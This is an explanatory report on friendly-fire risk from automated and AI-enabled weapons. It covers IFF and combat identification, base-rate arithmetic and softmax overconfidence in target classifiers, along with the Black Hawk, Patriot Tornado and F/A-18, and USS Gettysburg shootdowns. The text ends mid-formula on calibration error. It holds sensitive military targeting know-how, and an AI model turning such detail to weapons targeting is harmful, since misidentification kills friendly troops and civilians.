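# Friendly-fire risk from AI-enabled weapons and targeting systems

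## What is friendly fire, and how does a weapon tell friend from foe?

Friendly fire, also called fratricide, is an unintended attack on one's own or allied forces, made while trying to attack the enemy. It long predates computers. On a foggy evening in 1758, two detachments of the British Army in Pennsylvania, one of them under Colonel George Washington, mistook each other for the French and opened fire. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, puts the number of dead at between 13 and 40.

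Armed forces now use software to help identify targets. In an AI-enabled weapon, a machine-learning model (a program that derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer) helps to find, classify, select or follow targets. An error by the model can direct fire at friendly troops. Understanding how this happens requires knowing how crews and machines tell friends from enemies, and how often they failed to do so before these models were used.

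Definitions of friendly fire differ in breadth. The broadest covers anyone hurt by a weapon belonging to someone else on their own side, so a faulty shell that falls short counts. The narrowest, which the US Army's training command used in the early 1990s, covers only deliberate fire at friendly people or equipment mistaken for the enemy. Harm to civilians is a separate problem, although one mistake can cause both. The remedies also differ, because an allied truck can carry a transponder or report its position, but a family in a car cannot. A weapon could therefore rarely hit friendly forces and still kill many civilians.

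### How often it happens

Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%. It caused 17% of the 615 total casualties, dead and wounded. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* compared that figure with the older belief that such losses were less than 2%. That belief rested on a 1982 study in which Charles Shrader, an Army officer, examined 269 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam.

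Records of friendly fire include only the incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down. Casualty forms had no entry for friendly fire, and reporting an incident fully could end a career. Physical traces have sometimes revealed cases that the participants missed. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the US cruiser *Atlanta* counted nineteen hits from shells loaded with green dye, the colour used by another US cruiser, the *San Francisco*. In the Gulf War, depleted-uranium shells fired by US tanks left detectable uranium on whatever they hit.

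Medical surveys, which examine all the casualties of a unit, give much higher numbers. *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, an Army study by Steinweg, and the Office of Technology Assessment both used them to check the accepted rate. A battalion doctor in New Georgia and Burma attributed 16% of deaths and 19% of wounds to friendly fire, or 13% and 14% without weapons accidents. Autopsies of about a hundred men killed on Bougainville in 1944 attributed 24% of the deaths to friendly fire. For Vietnam, Army researchers counted wounds from four types of weapon that almost certainly belonged to US or allied troops, and these wounds alone made up 11% of casualties. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that 15 to 20% may be the norm. That is still a guess, though a better-founded one than 2%, because the surveys cover only a handful of units, several of them in jungle fighting.

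Friendly fire's share of deaths also depends on how many troops the enemy kills. If other causes had killed ten times as many Americans in 1991, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 3% of the total. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that anyone has become better at identifying targets.

Friendly fire doesn't always start with a wrong identification. The US Army classified 58 incidents of direct fire (fire at targets the shooter can see) from three wars, and attributed 45% to poor coordination and 26% to misidentified targets. RAND, a research organisation, studied 83 mock battles at the Army's National Training Center, where lasers record who hits whom, and found 18 cases of friendly fire. Half would not have happened if the shooter had known where a neighbouring unit was, and another third if the shooter had known where single stray vehicles were. The shooter needed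 a device that could identify the target itself only in the remaining sixth. Even software that recognises targets perfectly would not address some of these causes.

### From detection to the shot

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The equipment for it is most developed in air defence.

First a radar or camera detects something. The weapon system links successive detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, motion and assigned identity. A track can break when two aircraft fly so close together that they merge into one radar return, or when an aircraft disappears behind a mountain. When a return reappears, the radar alone cannot establish that it comes from the same aircraft, and the system may lose the identity attached to the old track.

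The crew, or the system itself, then uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio question and reply. An interrogator on the ship, fighter or missile battery transmits the question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft transmits the answer. Encryption prevents an enemy from answering as a friend would, and from sending false questions that make friendly aircraft give away their positions. But every friendly unit must hold the current keys, which change often.

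A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but lack of a response, in the words of the Office of Technology Assessment, "is not positive evidence that it is an enemy". The transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code, or the aircraft may belong to a neutral country or to an ally without compatible equipment. IFF therefore separates friends from unknowns, and identifying the enemies among the unknowns requires other information.

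Shared position data can reduce the number of unidentified objects. Link 16, an encrypted radio network that US and NATO forces use, lets aircraft, ships and ground batteries broadcast their own positions and exchange tracks. A crew can compare an unknown object's position with the reported positions of friendly units. This does not help identify a friendly unit that is off the network, and if one participant misidentifies an object, the error can spread to the others.

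Shape and behaviour are the next clues to a target's identity. Radar waves that bounce off a jet engine's spinning blades carry a pattern characteristic of the engine type, and radars and radios transmit in recognisable ways. But opposing sides can use the same equipment, as in 1991, when Syria fought on the American side with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq. Behaviour can also mislead. In the same war, a US tank unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction. Through his thermal sight, a gunner noticed the hot wheels typical of American infantry vehicles and called out to hold fire. The vehicles belonged to scouts from a neighbouring unit who had gone the wrong way. People do not always look so carefully. In 1941, British torpedo pilots hunting the German battleship *Bismarck* attacked HMS *Sheffield*, a British cruiser that looked nothing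 like it.

Rules of engagement then set how much evidence a crew needs before it may fire. A single attacker can cripple an aircraft carrier, so in wartime the Navy treats an approaching aircraft as hostile unless there is evidence that it is friendly or harmless. Where several layers of defence cover a wide area, an enemy who slips past one layer will meet another, so defenders hold fire on an aircraft that does not identify itself until they have positive evidence that it is hostile.

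The last step is the decision to fire, often made under time pressure and at long range. In *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (Garamone, 1999), an Army major working on combat identification complained that weapons could kill from farther away than crews could tell friend from foe.

### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

People can break this chain at several points even when no AI is involved. On 14 April 1994, over northern Iraq, the pilots of two US Air Force F-15 fighters mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down. All 26 people aboard died, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), testimony from GAO, the audit office of Congress.

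The Black Hawk helicopters were transmitting the wrong IFF code for the zone. The F-15s queried them in two modes and got no valid reply in one and only a momentary positive reply in the other. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft monitoring traffic in the zone, had tracked the helicopters as friendly. When the helicopters entered mountainous terrain, their returns disappeared. A controller believed they had landed and got permission to remove the friendly symbols. IFF returns later reappeared where the fighter pilots were reporting unknown aircraft, but nobody on the AWACS warned the pilots. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency from the F-15s.

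So the pilots went to look. The leader flew past at about 450 knots and reported two Hinds, a type of Soviet-built attack helicopter that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks on side mounts, which nobody had told the pilots to expect, and a Hind has small wings in much the same position. The second pilot reported seeing two helicopters, but later explained that he had not meant to confirm the type. The rules of engagement also required the pilots to try to establish the helicopters' nationality, and they did not try. They fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

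GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military inquiries, noted that the Air Force's accident board had concentrated on problems of command and control. A good AI image classifier might have caught the visual mistake, but it could not have restored the symbols that the AWACS crew had removed or put the pilots on the same frequency.

### What "automated" covers

Two questions tend to run together in discussions of automated weapons: how a system assigns an identity, and who or what decides to fire.

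Older systems classify objects by fixed rules. A programmer or crew might specify that an object counts as hostile if it gives no IFF reply, descends towards the ship and exceeds a set speed. An engineer can read such a rule, even if it is a bad one. For machine-learning systems, developers train a model on labelled images or radar signals. The model then classifies new objects using patterns that nobody wrote down and that may be hard to inspect.

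A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person who decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Either can run on fixed rules or on a learned model. For example, an old air-defence system in automatic mode may fire without a person's approval but contain no machine learning. A modern recognition model may only draw a box on a screen. The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003 and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024, belong with the older automated air defences.

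Human control can vary within a single system. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how officers and senior crew on ships with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, prepare packages of automatic and semi-automatic behaviour before a deployment, which the captain can then activate. The crew therefore makes part of the decision weeks before any target appears. The paper also predicts that, as such systems succeed, people's role will gradually shrink, first to supervision and then to that of a "killswitch operator". It bases this prediction on incentives rather than evidence from fielded weapons.

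### Attacking a friend, sparing an enemy

A crew or system can mistake a friend for an enemy and attack, or treat an enemy as harmless and let it through. For a given sensor and quality of evidence, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A recognition model usually produces a score, and someone chooses the score above which an object counts as hostile. Lowering that threshold catches more enemies but also labels more friends as hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment described a similar tradeoff in rules for soldiers, where rules strict enough to prevent nearly all friendly fire could let the enemy kill more soldiers than the rules save.

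On 28 January 2024, a drone attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 people. At first, it seemed that the defenders had spared the drone purely because they mistook it for a friendly one. A day after the attack, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited two unnamed officials who said the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning to base at the same time. Soon afterwards, The Hill's *Drone that killed US troops in Jordan likely evaded radars* reported US Central Command's first assessment, which was that the drone had probably escaped notice because it flew low.

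The Army's later investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, fits neither story well. An unknown object did appear on the radar screen about four minutes before the explosion. The watch team and its camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. Troops told investigators they had not seen the attacker on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or judged too distant to matter. The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The American drone seems to have contributed by drawing the team's attention, but the investigators did not find that anyone had labelled the attacker a friend.

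Tower 22 also had no weapon that could shoot a drone down, only electronic jamming equipment, and its radars did not classify objects as drones. The crew could certainly have ordered everyone to take cover. The case shows the harm that can result when a crew does not assess a track, but it is poor evidence for a looser rule on firing and provides no evidence about machine learning.

### Why half the "hostile" labels can be wrong

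How reliable a hostile label is depends on how many of the objects present are hostile, as well as on the quality of the system. Suppose an air-defence system is tracking 1,000 objects, 10 hostile and 990 friendly. It correctly labels 99% of the hostile objects, and its false hostile rate, the share of friendly objects that it labels hostile, is 1%. On average, it will label 9.9 hostile objects (99% of 10) and 9.9 friendly ones (1% of 990) as hostile, so half of its hostile labels will be wrong.

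Both figures are true of the same system: it mislabels 1% of friends, and 50% of the objects it calls hostile are friends. In general, if *p* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *s* the share of hostiles that the system catches and *f* the false hostile rate, then the chance that a "hostile" label is right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A few changes to the example show how much depends on *p* and *f*. The system catches 99% of hostiles in every row.

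| Hostiles among 1,000 tracks | False hostile rate | Hostiles flagged | Friends flagged | Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 | 9.99 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 0.99 | 9% |

A trial with equal numbers of friendly and hostile targets corresponds to the top row. A side that controls the air and has its own aircraft flying all day is nearer the bottom, where a crew that fires on every "hostile" label will mostly hit friends. The crew can't simply rely on the confidence score beside the label either, because the score is reliable only to the extent that the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

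The same arithmetic applies to a missing IFF reply. If 5% of the 990 friends fail to answer and none of the 10 hostiles answers correctly, about 50 of the 60 aircraft that give no valid reply are friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly reasoned in 1993 that where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably American or allied.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If the 19.8 flagged tracks go through another test with the same error rates, about 9.8 hostiles and 0.1 friends remain flagged. But independent checks are hard to get. When the two Black Hawks flew into the mountains in 1994, the AWACS crew lost their radar returns and IFF replies at the same time.

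## Why have automated air defences shot down their own side's aircraft?

US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a third over the Red Sea in December 2024. Official investigations of all three losses provide some of the best public evidence of how a heavily automated weapon comes to fire on its own side. Neither investigators nor journalists reported that machine learning played any part in Patriot or in Aegis, the *Gettysburg*'s air-defence system, so all the evidence here concerns older automated air defences.

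### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In the 2003 Iraq war, its task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a short summary of its classified report. The board noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but that crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery.

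At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second aircraft of a pair. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at about 17,900 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the accident data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

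Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. It recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them all as it descended towards its base without answering on IFF, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Cove, an Australian Army site, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the things the system analysed, and draws the lesson that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them.

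The missing IFF reply had a separate cause. Before engine start, ground crew checked the Tornado's Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew did not know their transponder was broken, so they could not use the procedure for returning with a broken one. According to the inquiry, a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

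The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but the battery had no codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though it is hard to judge how much the missing codes mattered, because a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had the voice and data links they lacked. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence summary calls this arrangement "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, away from its headquarters. The crew still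 made the decision to launch the missile.

The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reported that they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that their battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats, with little on the specific Iraqi ones or on how to spot a false alarm. The crew complied with the rules of engagement, but the inquiry criticised those rules as too weak to stop a crew from firing in self-defence on a friendly aircraft misclassified as a threat.

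The Tornado would probably have survived if the air defence crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew had no way to know that. If the symbol had been right, they could have lost the radar and perhaps their lives by waiting.

Decisions made far from the battery also contributed. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but those procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the likely arcs of their missiles. The instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The remedies that followed included an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail.

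### The attacked radar and the Navy F/A-18

In another of the 2003 incidents, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that was, according to the Defense Science Board's summary, "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter, and that the fighter attacked a radar in response. If so, the Patriot system's error led to the pilot's. A pilot whose instruments warn of a missile radar has good reason to shoot first, so an air defence system that tracks friendly aircraft as enemies also endangers its own crew.

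On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died instantly (The Register, 2004). Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies his death as one of the three incidents that the Defense Science Board examined. According to the board, crews fired at one aircraft classified as an anti-radiation missile and at another classified as a ballistic missile. The first was the Tornado, so White's jet must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile.

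Little else about the F/A-18 shootdown is public. The board did not explain in its summary how a jet came to be identified as a ballistic missile, and it cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. The Tornado case is therefore much stronger evidence about how Patriot went wrong.

The AI Incident Database, an online catalogue, has an entry for each of the two Patriot shootdowns and lists The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under both. The entries reflect a broad definition of AI and are not evidence that Patriot used a learned model.

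### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did well at its main task of defending against ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. On the board's figures, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their targets were friendly. Yet they shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The board gave the ratio of friendly to enemy objects as 4,000 to 1, though 41,000 sorties divided by nine missiles is nearer 4,600. As in the earlier base-rate example, such a ratio is dangerous even for an accurate system.

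The number of sorties is a poor measure of exposure, because some aircraft flew nowhere near a battery while others passed several. The board estimated that, across the roughly 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could be expected to cause an incident.

The board named three shortfalls. The first was that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. It had also done so in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. The second was in the exchange of information between air defences. Planners tended to assume that Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and Aegis ships shared tracks and had the same picture of the airspace, but the links and software to do this did not exist, and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

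The third was the way Patriot operated. Its procedures were largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. The board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but it was poorly suited to a war in which Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

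According to SpaceNews's summary, the board thought Patriot had too much autonomy. That only partly explains the Tornado shootdown, because people made the decision to fire, though they had almost nothing to check the symbol on the screen against. More operator control would have helped them only if it came with better information or more time. The recommendation also has a drawback, because each extra human check takes seconds that a crew may not have when many missiles arrive at once. The board expected future wars to be more demanding than this one, with Patriot defending against missiles and aircraft at the same time.

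### The *Gettysburg*, 22 December 2024

Twenty-one years later, the USS *Gettysburg* was escorting the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen had been attacking ships. The *Gettysburg* commanded the strike group's air defences. In December 2025 the Navy released its 152-page investigation of the shootdown with a brief statement, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) described the investigation as the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy published that day.

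The ship and the carrier had barely worked together. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the *Gettysburg* spent seven of the 45 days before the incident with the strike group, which it rejoined on 18 December. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the group had planned a ten-day joint exercise before the deployment but cut it to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast. One strike-group official told investigators that the exercise left no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

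On the night of the shootdown, the carrier's aircraft attacked targets in Yemen. The *Gettysburg* had taken no part in planning the strikes. The investigators found that members of its watch team did not understand the operation's timing, how the aircraft would return, or how the Houthis might respond.

Air Force Times published the most exact timeline. It uses Greenwich Mean Time, so the events fall late on 21 December, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

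The strikes began at about 17:00. The Link 16 data network was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against incoming drones and missiles. The *Gettysburg*'s commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he called his superiors to raise his concern. That night the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

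The defending jets then received orders to return to the carrier. Several things went wrong at about this time. One watch was handing over to the next in the *Gettysburg*'s combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. A helicopter was landing on deck, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the missiles were fired. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft might have filled the gap, but its radar was faulty. The ship's IFF also malfunctioned. Some radio calls went unacknowledged, and watchstanders on the *Gettysburg* believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

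Two F/A-18s on their way to the carrier appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown". The watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

At 23:25 the *Gettysburg* fired an SM-2 air-defence missile at the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft and was coming in to land. The jet's two crew members saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them. In the same minute, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the group had labelled a cruise missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

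By 23:26 the *Gettysburg* had fired at the second jet, whose crew had just watched the first one explode. The pilot lit the afterburners and told the weapons officer to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them (100 feet, according to The Aviationist) before falling into the sea. AP (2025) reported that the ship had stopped the missile shortly before impact, which is hard to reconcile with the crew's account that it shook their aircraft as it passed. The ship also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

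The strike group's battle watch captain, who could have overruled the ship, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. Even a much quicker order might not have saved the second jet, because the two launches were about a minute apart. The investigators still concluded that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

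### What was wrong with the ship's systems

The *Gettysburg*'s faults began before that night. Link 16 had been deteriorating for weeks, with repeated outages. Watchstanders said the display sometimes showed stale IFF data or failed to show replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF. At other times, they said, the system did not match IFF data with tracks from a network that pools radar data from several ships and aircraft.

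The War Zone reported that the people on watch during the shootdown did not know that IFF was not working. This matters as much as the fault itself, because a crew that believes its IFF is working will see an unanswered interrogation as a reason to suspect an enemy, while a crew that knows it is broken can draw no conclusion from the silence. According to Air Force Times, investigators described the problem on the *Gettysburg* as "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were functioning.

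Other ships had the same IFF problem. A Navy officer told reporters that it was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis, though the IFF fault may account for only part of that. The ship carried the latest version of Aegis, according to American Homefront Project (2025), a public-radio reporting project.

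The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed to the event, but the same article lists malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar. The statement makes sense only if "mechanical" excludes electronics and software.

Months before the Navy released its findings, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* gave a more detailed account. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, based it on unnamed sources. He wrote that the part of Aegis that handles IFF data had arrived on the ship with faults nobody had told the crew about. The software was delaying IFF replies, friendly aircraft's Link 16 position reports, and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators. The radar-sharing network was also down, and the ship had not reported the outage.

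According to Eyer, people identified the jet as friendly more than once. One operator received a valid IFF reply from it, but the ship then shut down much of its radar for the helicopter, and when the jet reappeared, someone misidentified it as an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

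Eyer also said that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before any launch and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid encrypted reply. If he is right, this safeguard stopped working when IFF failed, because replies could no longer get through. Designers could instead make the system block launches whenever IFF is faulty, but then a fault might leave a ship defenceless against real missiles. A prominent warning that IFF is down would carry much less risk, and the *Gettysburg*'s watch team seems not to have had one.

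Eyer's account is unofficial, and parts of it rest on his sources alone. The Navy's later statements support what he says about the IFF software and the degraded Link 16, but they do not confirm his claim that the Navy delivered software with serious known faults and hid those faults from the crew.

### The finding against the captain

The investigators placed most of the blame on the commanding officer. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and judged it wrong given all the information available to him. He had lost awareness of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. They also criticised the wider strike group, whose watchstanders had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Breaking Defense and AP also reported criticism that the crew had relied too heavily on the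 ship's technology.

The investigators did not accept that broken equipment made the shootdown unavoidable. Eyer, by contrast, called the engagement "inevitable" once the faults had combined, although several people in his own account could have stopped it. The evidence better supports the investigators, since at least some people in the strike group recognised the jets as friendly. But the correct report is easier to pick out afterwards than at the time, when other reports are wrong or missing and real missiles have been arriving. The investigators acknowledged that some of the actions that constrained the captain were beyond his control.

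Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reported that the Navy relieved him of command, but Station HYPO published Eyer's view that this was a change of command, not a dismissal for cause. The Navy redacted the names of those it held responsible and any punishments. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. The Navy started 15 training initiatives.

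### Comparing the cases

The Tornado and the *Gettysburg* are the two shootdowns with enough public detail to compare closely.

| | Tornado, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a descending jet met them | IFF data went stale or did not match the right tracks, and other ships had the same problem |
| Equipment | The Tornado's transponder failed without warning; the battery lacked Mode 1 codes and its own data link | Link 16 had repeated outages; the ship's radar coverage was reduced and the Hawkeye's radar was faulty |
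| Crew | The Patriot crew trusted the label and fired within about a minute, as their training and rules allowed | The watch team mistook unknown tracks for missiles and did not know that IFF had failed |
| Organisation | Planners routed aircraft without allowing for Patriot positions and sent the battery to war before its communications equipment arrived | The ship missed the strike planning and had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the group |

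The Patriot and *Gettysburg* incidents differ most in who assigned the wrong identity. Patriot's computer labelled the Tornado a missile, and the crew acted on the label. On the *Gettysburg*, the tracks were "unknown", and according to the published accounts, the crew concluded that they were cruise missiles. Tighter classification criteria might therefore have saved the Tornado, but for the two F/A-18s, a correct friendly identification needed to reach the people deciding whether to fire.

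The inquiries also judged the crews differently. The Patriot crew followed the rules and still killed two allies, so the rules were unsafe in those conditions. According to the Navy, key members of the *Gettysburg*'s crew did not follow the proper steps, although they had enough time to do so. Better discipline could plausibly prevent a repeat of the *Gettysburg* case, but it would do little to prevent a repeat of the Patriot case.

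A working IFF exchange would probably have prevented either shootdown. The RAF inquiry reached that conclusion about the Tornado, and The War Zone reported that a working IFF system would have identified the F/A-18s properly. Both defences relied heavily on a single source to identify friendly aircraft, and when it failed, the people deciding whether to shoot didn't know. Both crews had also recently faced real missiles, which must have made it easy to believe another was coming.

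### Which lessons apply to AI

AI-enabled weapons would be prone to some of the same failures. If developers train a model on recorded flights in which friendly aircraft nearly always answer IFF, the model will probably learn to treat the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy, a rule much like the one Patriot's programmers wrote. It would then misidentify a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed, unless it also had good information about whether the IFF equipment was working.

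Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy attacks and for missiles from all over the world, but it was used against a few Iraqi missiles among thousands of friendly flights. Learned models can face a similar mismatch, called distribution shift, when the conditions in use differ from the training or test data. Shared software is another problem, because a fault in Aegis, the system on the *Gettysburg*, could affect many ships at once. Copies of one model on hundreds of weapons would also share its errors, and two weapons running the same model could not serve as independent checks on each other.

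As with the Black Hawks in 1994, better recognition software would not have fixed the organisational failures, such as the Patriot battery's missing radios or the *Gettysburg*'s two-day exercise.

Other lessons may not carry over to AI, because a learned model might have avoided some of the same mistakes. A Tornado is much larger than an anti-radiation missile and flies differently for most of its journey, so a model trained on detailed radar signatures might have told them apart where a few broad criteria did not. If Eyer's account is right, an operator on the *Gettysburg* recognised the F/A-18 by its radar emissions, and software that used the same evidence properly might have helped.

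A learned model is likely to be harder to repair, however. The RAF inquiry could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met, explain why they were too broad and recommend tighter ones. An engineer could then change them and predict much of the effect. Developers of a learned model can add examples like the one it got wrong and retrain it, but they must then test the new version widely, because training that corrects one error can introduce others.

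## How can target-recognition software be wrong and confident?

Software that recognises targets in images usually puts a number beside each label, such as "tank, 94%". The number looks like the chance that the label is right, and a crew short of time will probably read it that way, but it is often much too high. The evidence for this, unlike the evidence from Patriot and Aegis, comes from machine-learning systems. These are experiments and decision-support systems, and the reported errors occurred in tests and surveillance, not in attacks on friendly troops.

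### From pixels to a score

An image classifier takes numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to edges and patches of texture, and later ones combine these into larger patterns, such as a row of wheels or a gun barrel. During training, an algorithm compares the classifier's output with labels that people gave the images, and adjusts the classifier's internal values to reduce the error. A classifier trained to recognise tanks may come to rely on their tracks and turrets, or on the sand that surrounded most of the tanks in the training images.

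The last layer produces one raw score for each label on a fixed list. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores *z* into percentages that add up to 100:

percentage for label *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), where the sum runs over all the labels.

Suppose the labels are "enemy tank", "friendly tank" and "truck", with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing 54.6 by 58.3 gives 0.94, so the display shows "enemy tank, 94%".

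Now suppose the camera is pointing at a combine harvester, which never appeared in training, and the raw scores are −6, −9 and −10. Scores that low often mean that the image doesn't closely match any label. But the display still shows "enemy tank, 94%", because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same as before. The percentage only compares the labels on the list with each other, so it can be high even when the right label is missing.

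Training also tends to inflate the percentages. The usual penalty for each training image is the negative logarithm of the share that the model gives to the correct label, so the penalty is 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. More extreme scores therefore lower the penalty even when the label is already right. Doubling the raw scores from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 leaves the label unchanged but raises its share from 94% to 99.7%. A large model can get nearly all its training images right, so making its scores more extreme lowers the penalty on nearly all of them. It then gives similarly extreme scores to new images, on which it makes more mistakes.

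Some detectors score each label separately, so all the scores can be low at once. That removes the harvester problem in principle, but the same training penalty still favours extreme scores.

### Measuring the gap

If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the labels it gives at 90% confidence will be correct. To check this, testers run the model on images whose true labels they have, sort its answers into groups by stated confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

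ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|,

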